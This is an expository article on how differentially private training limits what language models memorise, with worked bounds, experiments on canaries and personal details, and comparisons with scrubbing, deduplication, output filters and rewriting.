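Differential privacy limits how much one unit of training data can change a model, but not which kinds of fact the model learns. A privately trained model can keep a personal detail without breaking the guarantee if it would have learned that detail from the rest of its training text.

Whether a differentially private model keeps a personal detail depends on where else the detail appears. A card number may appear in only one email, while a home address may appear in forty emails from a dozen people. The model may also infer a person's age, even if the age appears nowhere in the training text, because most people who write the same way are students.

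### A detail in a single record

Suppose that someone's age appears in one training record, and that an attacker would guess it correctly with probability q if the record were missing. This q is the baseline guess rate. In August 2026 Che and colleagues published the highest success rate that a guarantee allows. For one guess and a delta of zero, it is

chance of extraction ≤ the smaller of e^ε × q and 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − q)

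The first limit is the bound already applied to the planted secrets, without delta. The second comes from swapping the two datasets in the definition, which shows that adding the record can divide the chance of a wrong guess by at most e^ε. That chance was 1 − q without the record, so it is at least e^(−ε) × (1 − q) with it.

For details that are hard to guess, e^ε × q is the lower limit. The other expression takes over once q exceeds 1/(e^ε + 1), which is about 1 in 8 at an epsilon of 2 and 1 in 3,000 at an epsilon of 8. These are the resulting ceilings when all values of a detail are equally likely:

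| Detail | Baseline guess rate | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 2 | Epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no diagnosis | 50% | 82% | 93% | 99.98% |
| Age (100 values) | 1% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 99.97% |
| Birth date (35,000 values) | 0.003% | 0.008% | 0.02% | 8.5% |
| Nine-digit number | 1 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 7 in a billion | 0.0003% |

At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee still protects a nine-digit number well but places almost no limit on what an attacker could learn about an age. A tester can also prove least about ages, because their maximum exposure is low.

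The formula also shows how many values a detail needs before a guarantee protects it. To keep the chance of extraction below a chosen risk of at most 50%, it is enough to have

number of equally likely values ≥ guesses × e^ε ÷ risk

To keep the chance of a correct single guess to 10% at most, a detail must have at least 74 equally likely values at an epsilon of 2, and about 29,800 at an epsilon of 8. An age has about 100 possible values, which is enough at an epsilon of 2 but far too few at 8.

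These ceilings describe the worst case. A program that publishes a single age could reach one. If the person's record is missing, the program picks one of 100 ages at random. If the record is present, it publishes the true age 99.97% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. This program satisfies an epsilon of 8, although it almost always reveals the age. Che and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that no lower ceiling would hold for every private program. DP-SGD has no step that singles out an age, so in practice it should leak much less.

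*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) quotes a slightly different formula, which gives 6.9% and 96.8% for an age when epsilon is 2 and 8 respectively, so the choice of formula makes little difference to the conclusion.

The baseline guess rate includes everything the attacker knows without the record, including anything the rest of the training text reveals. In one of Che and colleagues' tests, a simple program released noisy counts of the strings in its data with an epsilon of 1. An attacker with four guesses recovered a planted secret 41% of the time. The secret had so few likely values that four guesses would have succeeded 35.5% of the time anyway, and with that baseline the guarantee allowed a success rate of up to 76%. When the secret was one of 1,024 equally likely values, the same attack succeeded about 1% of the time.

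### What counts as one unit

An epsilon has little meaning until the developer states what it protects. The unit of privacy is whatever the definition allows someone to add to or remove from the training data:

| Unit | What it contains | A detail it covers | A detail it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | A block of text, such as 1,024 tokens | A card number in one passage | The same number later in a long document |
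| Record | One email, review or medical note | Everything in that email | The same detail in a reply |
| User | All the text that one user contributed | A password the user typed a hundred times | What other people wrote about the user |

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) argues that a single example is too small a unit to protect when training a phone keyboard to predict the next word. Each word a person types is a separate training example, so one user may contribute thousands. A user may also type the same sensitive phrase several times.

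They therefore moved the clipping and noise from examples to users. In each round, the program selects users at random, computes one model update from each user's text, and treats that update as DP-SGD treats the gradient of one example. Each user's total effect on the round stays within the clipping limit, however often that user has typed a phrase.

User-level differential privacy need not make the model much less accurate, but training takes far more computation. McMahan and colleagues trained a non-private model on text from 763,430 users, and it predicted 17.5% of words correctly after 4,120 rounds with 100 users each. Their private model reached the same accuracy with a user-level epsilon of 4.6, but needed 4,980 rounds with about 5,000 users each, roughly 60 times as much computation. They calculated that the same training on data from 100 million users would have an epsilon of 1.2,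 because each user would take part in a much smaller share of the rounds.

The same epsilon therefore gives a much stronger guarantee when the protected unit is a user than when it is a sequence. A developer can convert a guarantee for small units into one for larger units, but epsilon grows quickly.

### A detail repeated across records

Suppose that k records contain the same phone number, and someone removes them one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Removing all k therefore changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε). In other words, k copies weaken the guarantee from ε to at most kε. This property is called group privacy. Delta grows as well, to

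δ × (e^(kε) − 1) ÷ (e^ε − 1)

McMahan and colleagues considered using this conversion to protect whole users but rejected it because the resulting privacy guarantee would have been too weak. A user with 250 records and a record-level epsilon of 2 would have a user-level epsilon of 500, which is too large to provide meaningful protection.

Copies also matter for VaultGemma, whose guarantee covers single sequences. According to *VaultGemma*, the team sampled some sources more often than others for the training data, so the same document could appear up to seven times, although for most sources it appeared fewer than three times. Repeated sequences count as separate units, so a person who posted a phone number once, on one page, may have had it in seven protected units. A long document could also be split across several sequences.

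At VaultGemma's epsilon of 2, group privacy gives these ceilings for recovering a random nine-digit number with one guess:

| Sequences containing the number | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 in a billion |
| 7 | 0.12% |
| 10 | about 49% |
| 11 or more | no useful limit |

An easily guessed detail loses its protection after fewer copies. With a delta of zero, the upper limit for an age rises from 7.4% when it appears in one record to 55% when it appears in two. For three records, multiplying epsilon by the number of copies gives a limit of 99.8%, but applying the original formula one record at a time gives a tighter limit of 94%. Che and colleagues found a similar gap for another measure of memorisation.

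A rough calculation for VaultGemma gives an idea of how many copies of a detail a model needs in practice before it learns it. Training used each sequence about four times, and each use could push the parameters by at most the clipping limit. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in any one direction adds up to about 0.614 × √100,000, or 194 times the clipping limit. It would therefore take about 48 sequences, all pushing in exactly the same direction with full force, to match the typical noise. Real gradients are less consistent, and real optimisers do more than add up the pushes, so this is only a guide. It suggests that a phone number in eleven sequences has no useful formal protection but would probably still be lost in the noise, while the model might well learn one that appears in thousands.

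Small experiments also suggest that private training keeps a model from memorising details that appear several times. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open model, with epsilons from 0.05 to 16 and planted canaries up to eight times each. They extracted none of the canaries. Planting a canary changed the model's score for it by at most 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. In training without privacy, the average change was 0.007 for one copy and 0.552 for eight. For most of these settings, the formal ceiling was too high to explain the result.

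### Leakage measured at an epsilon of 8

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) found some leakage from private models trained on real text. They fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on European court cases, the Enron emails and reviews of healthcare facilities. The private versions had an epsilon of 8 for each record. They had every model generate about 4 million tokens, then counted how many of the personal details in the training data appeared in the output.

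They also ran a test in which the attacker saw a training passage with one detail blacked out and had to choose the right one from 100 candidates. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

| Training text | Details generated, non-private | Details generated, private | Right choice from 100, non-private | Right choice from 100, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% | 70.1% | 8.3% |
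| Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% | 28.3% | 4.3% |

The often-quoted figure that differentially private models leak about 3% of personal details comes from the court cases. The share was twice as high for the healthcare reviews, where private training also reduced leakage the least.

Repetition explains part of the leakage. A detail that occurred twice as often in the training data tended to appear about twice as often in the output. Details that occurred only once sometimes leaked from the non-private models but never from the private ones. The private models also produced no real phone numbers from the Enron emails, though they produced email addresses with about as many tokens. Lukas and colleagues point out that an email address usually resembles its owner's name.

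Some of the remaining 3% may not be memorisation. A model that has learned which surnames are common in court cases will sometimes write a name that happens to be in the records. Lukas and colleagues tried to rule this out by discarding details that also appeared in a large sample of text from the original GPT-2. But that model had not learned the style of the court's judgments, so it would have guessed different names. The private models' results also hardly changed with size (3.0%, 3.2% and 3.0%), while the non-private results rose from 9.4% to 23.0%. If the private models were memorising names, the larger ones would probably have memorised more. A private model trained on other cases from the same court would have shown how many of the names could be guessed without memorisation.

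The same doubt applies to the attacker's 8.3% success rate, compared with 1% for blind guessing. A passage about a Turkish applicant makes Turkish names more likely, whether or not the model has memorised the case.

### Phrases repeated by one user or by many

User-level training should be better at removing details that one person repeats. In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) tested this on a small next-word prediction model trained on posts by 392,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They planted 90 canaries, each made of five random words. For each canary, they picked a few users at random and replaced between 1% and 100% of those users' posts with the canary. The most common canaries occurred about 24,500 times across roughly 100 users.

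They then ran two tests. One gave the model a canary's first two words and checked whether it ranked the remaining three above two million random alternatives. The other gave it only the first word and used beam search to look for the whole canary among the five most likely continuations. The private model had a user-level epsilon of 18.8. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers shuffled all the posts and dealt them out to invented users, which scattered each canary's copies among many more people:

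| How the posts were grouped | Training | Canaries ranked first | Canaries found by beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their real users | Non-private | 26 | 2 |
| By their real users | Clipping only | 11 | 0 |
| By their real users | Private | 12 | 0 |
| Shuffled among invented users | Non-private | 65 | 58 |
| Shuffled among invented users | Clipping only | 58 | 49 |
| Shuffled among invented users | Private | 48 | 42 |

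Thakkar and colleagues describe the private model as resilient to memorising canaries inserted thousands of times. The beam search supports this, since it found none of the canaries, but the ranking test does not. In that test 12 canaries ranked first. A canary that was never inserted would rank first only about once in two million times, so the model had clearly memorised those 12. When posts are grouped by their real users, clipping accounts for the whole improvement over non-private training.

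The privacy guarantee can't explain the low numbers either. An epsilon of 18.8 sets no useful limit on the chance that a canary ranks first among two million candidates, even if only one user typed it. These canaries came from several users, which weakens the guarantee further.

How much a differentially private model memorises depends heavily on the unit of data that the guarantee protects. In the shuffled version, the canaries occurred as often as before and the epsilon was the same, but the private model memorised four times as many, and an attacker who knew one word could recover nearly half of them. Clipping limits each user's contribution, so it does little against a phrase that appears in thousands of users' data.

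### When other people write about someone

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) base a general objection on this weakness. People use language to communicate and routinely write about each other, so removing one person's text does not remove that person's secrets from what others have written.

In the main example, Alice tells Bob by text message that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children, then tells Charlie about the divorce. If a developer deletes all of Alice's messages, Bob's messages still reveal the divorce. Deleting the whole conversation between Alice and Bob still leaves Bob's conversation with Charlie. A user-level guarantee for Alice covers only her own messages.

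Group privacy helps little because its guarantee weakens as more people share a secret. Brown and colleagues argue that the secret doesn't become less sensitive when more people know it. More than 300 journalists exchanged messages about the Panama Papers for over a year before publishing. With an epsilon of 2 for each user, the guarantee for a secret shared by 300 people has an epsilon of 600. A developer also can't know in advance how many people will discuss a given secret.

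Lukas and colleagues describe the same gap as the difference between hiding who wrote a text and hiding whom it is about. They think hiding the writer is a reasonable substitute for hiding the subject when few people share the information.

The objection describes the guarantee correctly, but it applies less to some of the examples than it may seem. Brown and colleagues found an Enron employee who had emailed his wife's social security number to a colleague. The wife had written none of the emails, so a user-level guarantee would not cover her as a user. But it would limit the effect of everything in her husband's emails, including facts about other people. As long as the number appeared only there, she had the same protection as he did. Her protection weakens when the colleague quotes the email in a reply.

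Brown and colleagues also accept that training with differential privacy is better than training without it, and that real leakage is often much lower than the proven limit. They worry that developers will present the guarantee as a promise to keep people's secrets. They conclude that developers should train language models on text that its authors intended for the public.

One response is to define the unit of privacy by where the secret appears instead of by who wrote the text. Brown and colleagues mention treating all the conversations a user took part in, including other people's replies, as one unit. This would cover Bob's question about custody but not his message to Charlie, and it is harder to implement when each person's text stays on their own phone.

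*User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2022) extends the protected unit to one user together with one sensitive entity, such as a name, a place or a phone number. Removing a unit removes all of that user's sentences and every sentence by anyone that contains the entity. If twenty employees quote the same social security number, the sentences containing it all belong to one unit, so the guarantee doesn't weaken with each copy.

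This approach needs software that can find the entities. Lai and colleagues report that spaCy, a text-analysis program, found more than 94% of the sensitive information that human workers had marked. To cover the rest, they treat each sentence that appears harmless as a separate sensitive entity. A phone number that the software misses in one sentence is therefore still protected. But if the software misses the same number in ten sentences, those sentences count as ten separate entities, and the number's protection weakens as it would under group privacy.

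Entity-level privacy is also hard to apply to secrets that have no fixed wording. "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" contains no name or number, so nothing connects it to Alice's own messages. Brown and colleagues call the ideal "secret-level" differential privacy and argue that it would require someone to decide where each secret begins and ends. Developers like differential privacy largely because it doesn't require that decision.

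### Patterns shared by a population

A privately trained model should keep whatever it can learn from many people. McMahan and colleagues aimed for a model that learns language patterns common to many users without memorising any individual's text, but some of those common patterns reveal personal details.

For example, a differentially private model trained on enough posts from Melbourne can learn that people there write about hook turns. If a new user complains about waiting to make one, the model can infer that the person lives in Melbourne. Deleting all of the user's earlier posts from the training data would barely change this inference, so the inference uses none of the privacy budget.

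In Che and colleagues' formula, q includes these inferences. If a model trained without someone's record would identify their city 80% of the time, then an 80% success rate is compatible with every epsilon, even zero, because differential privacy limits only how much the record can add. In the clinical experiment, private training would limit the gap between patients inside and outside the training data, but the model could still be used to infer details about both groups from their medications.

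Liu and colleagues also point out that differential privacy limits the ratio between an attacker's chances of extracting a detail with the model and without it, whereas someone whose phone number a chatbot gives out cares about the absolute chance of that happening. They measured both the ratio and the absolute chance for short passages from the Enron emails, using a fine-tuned GPT-2 and the original model. The fine-tuned model was likely to produce some passages, but not much more likely than the original. Fine-tuning made other passages far more likely, though they remained very unlikely overall.

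They conclude that a model can satisfy differential privacy and still reveal text, or withstand extraction without being private. This is consistent with the ceiling from Che and colleagues, who prove that if a private model reveals a secret more often than some chosen risk, the baseline guess rate must already have been above a certain level. Private models can therefore reveal text frequently only if it was fairly easy to guess or to learn from elsewhere. For a random card number in one record, a low epsilon makes extraction unlikely.

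A phone number that appears on hundreds of business pages is harder to protect. Removing any one page would leave the number on the others, so a model can satisfy a page-level privacy guarantee and still give the number to everyone who asks. If the number now belongs to a private individual, that person gets the calls meant for the business.

### Rare facts and small groups

Noise hides a fact when few examples support it, whether or not the fact is private. The rough figure of 48 sequences for VaultGemma applies equally to a patient's address, the symptoms of a rare disease and the grammar of a dialect with few writers. Feldman's argument about rare groups implies that this lowers a model's accuracy, because some of the rare examples it fails to learn would have helped with new cases.

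The loss of accuracy falls mainly on people who differ from the majority. Ramesh and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on this by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy*. An average can hide such an effect. McMahan and colleagues found that their private keyboard model behaved much like the non-private one, but they compared the models' behaviour on the most common words, where one would expect the least damage. A small group may also benefit, because a model that has learned little about the group has less information from which to infer its members' personal details.

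Private fine-tuning can also lead a model to make up facts, as Ramesh and colleagues found with VaultGemma's private initial training. They fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of them too recent to have been in its original training data. They then checked its own articles on those topics in the same way:

| Version of GPT-J | Claims that Wikipedia supported |
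|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Non-private fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private, epsilon 16 | 33.8% |
| Private, epsilon 8 | 31.6% |

At an epsilon of 8, fine-tuning taught the model nothing measurable about the new topics. The differences are small, and the one between non-private training and an epsilon of 16 was statistically significant in some analyses but not all. Human reviewers found a similar pattern. In the better articles, they gave the non-private model's claims an average accuracy score of 0.51, compared with 0.43 for the private model at an epsilon of 16.

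Ramesh and colleagues think noise contributes to these errors by spreading the model's probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also found that private models tend to repeat the same false statements. If they do the same with contact details, a private model might give several users the same wrong phone number for a business, and the number's owner could reasonably conclude that the model had memorised it.

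## Scrubbing, deduplication and output filters compared with private training

Because differentially private training reduces accuracy so much and requires so much computation, developers more often use three other methods. Before training, scrubbing replaces personal details in the text, and deduplication deletes repeated passages. Output filters check the model's output for text copied from its training data, without changing how the model is trained.

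### Scrubbing

A scrubber searches for certain types of details, such as names and card numbers, and replaces each one with a placeholder. If it recognises a card number, it removes every copy from the emails, whatever the surrounding words.

A recent example is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small language model that labels every token in a document and then joins the labelled tokens into complete details. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) lists eight labels: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and passwords or similar secrets. The date label covers a birth date or birth year, but no label covers an age.

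On a large benchmark of invented text, the filter found 98% of the tokens it should have. It did much worse with unusual formats, finding 67% when digits were spelled out as words and 63% when extra spaces broke up a detail. It also relies on nearby clues. It found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "my home landline number", but only 32% of those that stood alone. The figures for addresses were 41% and 21%. De Bourcy and colleagues warn developers not to treat the filter as a guarantee of anonymity.

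*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the filter on 32 benchmarks. Average F1 scores were 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for names, which vary more between cultures. Uppala's conclusion that the filter collapses on non-Latin scripts seems too strong. The reported scores of 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian are for names in general text, where the filter scored only 0.40 in English, and its developers trained it to find private individuals. On invented private text, de Bourcy and colleagues measured a recall (the share of true details found) of 89% in Russian and 86% in Arabic.

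In the Secret Sharer experiments, Carlini and colleagues tried to remove secrets without listing the types of detail to look for. They trained two models on separate parts of the data and removed every sentence to which the models gave clearly different log-perplexities. An ordinary sentence should get similar values from both models, while a secret should get a lower value from the model trained on it. The method missed some secrets. It also cannot work for a secret that appears in both parts, because both models can memorise it and give it similar log-perplexities.

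*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that after researchers removed certain email addresses from the training data and retrained the model, other addresses could become extractable. A scrubber that catches most addresses may therefore make the ones it misses easier to extract.

### Deduplication

Deduplication software usually looks for long runs of identical text. One method sorts every position in the training data by the text that follows it, which places identical passages next to each other. The software then keeps one copy and deletes the others.

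*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) showed why deduplication helps. In the models tested, a passage that occurred ten times in the training data came up in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. The paper also compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on ordinary data and the other on data without repeated runs of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data and the second produced 68,090, about 20 times fewer. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting text.

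Deduplication with a 50-token threshold can miss repeated personal details. A phone number is only a few tokens long, so if ten people each mention it in their own words, no long run repeats and all ten copies stay. Small changes to a longer passage can also break up the repeated text enough to evade the threshold. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test with ten copies of a planted sequence. Replacing four tokens in the copies reduced the score for detecting that the model had trained on the sequence only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance.

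Large training sets cause a further problem, because developers usually split them into parts, or shards, and deduplicate each one separately. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) analyses what this leaves behind. If C copies fall at random into N shards and each shard keeps one of its copies, the expected number left is

copies left = N × [1 − (1 − 1/N)^C]

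With 100 shards, 10,000 copies shrink to 100, but ten copies shrink only to 9.6. The paper treats this pattern as desirable for learning and builds a method around it. The pattern is much less desirable for privacy, because some models memorise a phone number after ten occurrences in fine-tuning.

However, the model trained on the German discharge summaries did not memorise even the names in document headers, which were among the most frequent, unless Szep and colleagues raised the learning rate about tenfold. If sensitive text remains after cleaning, Wei and colleagues recommend adding more ordinary text and placing the sensitive text early in training, because their models could forget planted text that did not appear again.

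### Output filters

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocks exact copying. The filter checks whether each token the model proposes would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. They stored the runs in a Bloom filter to make the check fast. This compact data structure never misses a stored run but occasionally flags one that was not stored.

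The filter used in the experiments took up 1.6 GB for 800 GB of training text, because it stored only runs that occurred at least ten times. Storing every run would have taken 40.5 GB. The smaller filter would not have stopped the model from reciting a sentence that occurred once. Even a full filter could miss a card number, which may be shorter than ten tokens, if the model put it in a new sentence.

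The filter made the output less like the training text on average, but models still produced near copies with small changes in spelling, punctuation or spacing. Many of the passages that remained close to the original were lists of numbers. Ippolito and colleagues found that a similar filter in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot let through lightly altered copies even in response to ordinary prompts. In their tests of unfiltered models, counting near copies as well as exact ones as much as doubled the measured memorisation. The *Great Gatsby* result from Cooper and colleagues in 2026 is consistent with these findings.

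An output filter does not change the model's parameters, so anyone who can run the model without the filter has access to everything the model has stored. Developers can instead train a finished model to withhold personal details, an approach Szep and colleagues compared with private fine-tuning. When they drew 32 random answers to each prompt, the models trained to withhold names leaked considerably less than the privately fine-tuned models. Private fine-tuning did better on another test, where it reduced the number of names from the discharge summaries in the output by more than 60%, but its results varied a lot between runs. It is also unclear how much stored information is removed by training a model to withhold it, since attackers recovered passages from ChatGPT that it would not complete when asked normally.

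### The 2022 test of predictive-text models

In *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022) compared several methods on the same task. They wrote 50 sentences that would embarrass someone, such as "To win the 2015 computer vision contest I faked results", and planted them in a collection of Reddit posts. They put each sentence into 32 to 256 training examples, several times in each. They trained the models for one pass through the data, then gave them each sentence without its last two words and counted how many they completed correctly.

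They tested LSTMs trained from scratch and DistilGPT2, an existing transformer with 82 million parameters. Private training needs large batches, so they also trained a non-private DistilGPT2 with the same batch size for comparison. These are the numbers of sentences completed, out of 50, with results for the largest LSTM:

| Model | Protection | In 128 examples | In 256 examples | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
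| LSTM | None | 46 | 50 | 3.90 |
| LSTM | Scrubbing | 41 | 46 | 3.93 |
| LSTM | Vocabulary cut from 25,000 to 15,000 words | 36 | 40 | 3.82 |
| LSTM | Dropout of 30% | 48 | 50 | 3.91 |
| LSTM | Strong weight decay | 10 | 47 | 4.14 |
| DistilGPT2 | None | 50 | 50 | 3.42 |
| DistilGPT2 | Scrubbing | 48 | 48 | 3.48 |
| DistilGPT2, large batches | None | 25 | 50 | 3.50 |
| DistilGPT2, large batches | Private, epsilon 8 | not tested | 0 | 3.78 |

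Scrubbing removed the final words of only two sentences, and both were dates. Where other methods failed, strong weight decay partly worked, but only in the LSTMs. The setting in the table was 20 times stronger than the one that gave the best predictions. Private training left no sentence recoverable, even when the researchers considered the model's four best completions.

Downey and colleagues deliberately wrote the test sentences in everyday words so that a scrubber would not recognise them. The result therefore does not show how well scrubbing removes card numbers. The privacy guarantee cannot explain the zero for private training, because under group privacy an epsilon of 8 for one example becomes 2,048 for a sentence that appears in 256 examples.

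### Scrubbing and rewriting medical records

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison with current models in *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (October 2026). They generated 5,000 medical records of fictitious patients and added 100 more, each listing a drug with an invented name. They included each of these 100 records between 1 and 64 times and fine-tuned two open models on the combined data.

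Besides scrubbing with OpenAI's Privacy Filter and private training, the experiments included two forms of rewriting, in which another language model paraphrases every record before training. Plain rewriting kept all the medical facts, while privacy-aware rewriting replaced rare or distinctive details with plausible fictional ones. The experiments also included Goldfish, which leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training loss.

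They measured exposure by ranking each invented drug name among 6,301 candidates, so the maximum is 12.6 bits:

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B: mean exposure | Qwen3.5-4B: ranked first | gpt-oss-20b: mean exposure | gpt-oss-20b: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| Non-private | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| Scrubbing | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 53% | 8.90 | 37% |
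| Rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
| Private, epsilon 8 | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

Scrubbing made almost no difference because drug names are not among the eight types of information the filter targets. The filter also missed some of what it should have removed. In one record that Zhao and colleagues print, it replaced the name, address and social security number but left the patient's age, sex, full date of birth and every diagnosis.

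Privacy-aware rewriting came close to private training on average exposure, and the resulting models predicted unseen records nearly as well as the non-private ones. Private training reduced accuracy much more. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider this kind of rewriting the best overall compromise. However, a few secrets got through completely, which the average doesn't show. The software rewrites each copy of a record separately, so if a record occurs 64 times, there are 64 chances for its secret to be left in. The results also depend heavily on the model that does the rewriting. When the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B did the privacy-aware rewriting, 24% of the drug names still ranked first in the Qwen model.

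Rewriting also makes some of the data false. In the same patient's record, GPT-5.5 changed the age from 29 to 42 and replaced a heart bypass with a less invasive procedure. A model trained on many such records could learn wrong links between age and disease. The tests did not measure whether this happens.

### One sentence through all four methods

Suppose that twelve websites carry the same article, which includes the sentence "Nell Harbury, 34, from Ludlow, paid with card 4417 2290 6835 1175". (The person and the number are invented.) If each method works as intended, this is what happens to it:

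| Method | What the model trains on | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing | "(name), 34, from Ludlow, paid with card (account number)", twelve times | The age, and the town unless the scrubber treats it as an address |
| Deduplication | The full sentence, once | All four details, though the model is less likely to memorise them |
| Output filter | The full sentence, twelve times | All four details in the parameters, and in any answer that words them differently |
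| Private training | The full sentence, twelve times, with a limit on the effect of each copy | Details that the twelve copies together, or other text, make learnable |

Deduplication and private training each compensate for the other's main weakness. At VaultGemma's settings, the guarantee allows up to a 46% chance of recovering a random sixteen-digit number in one guess if the number occurs in twelve sequences. If deduplication first reduces the twelve copies to one, the limit falls to about one in nine billion. For this reason, Kandpal and colleagues recommend deduplication even with a strong privacy guarantee.

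Deduplication alone would still leave one copy, which can be enough for a model to memorise it. Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen model without differential privacy and gave it the text before a drug name from a record that occurred once. The model produced the name 16% of the time. Private training limits what the model can learn from that one copy.

The combination works less well if the twelve sites quote only the sentence and write their own text around it. The sentence is about 25 tokens long, so a 50-token threshold would leave all twelve copies in place. Scrubbing would help because it can remove the card number from each copy.

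Nell Harbury's age is harder to protect. Scrubbing would probably leave it in the text, and the privacy guarantee is weaker for an age than for a card number. If another page lists her among the pupils who left school in a certain year, a model could infer her age from that, even if the developer had deleted the original sentence.
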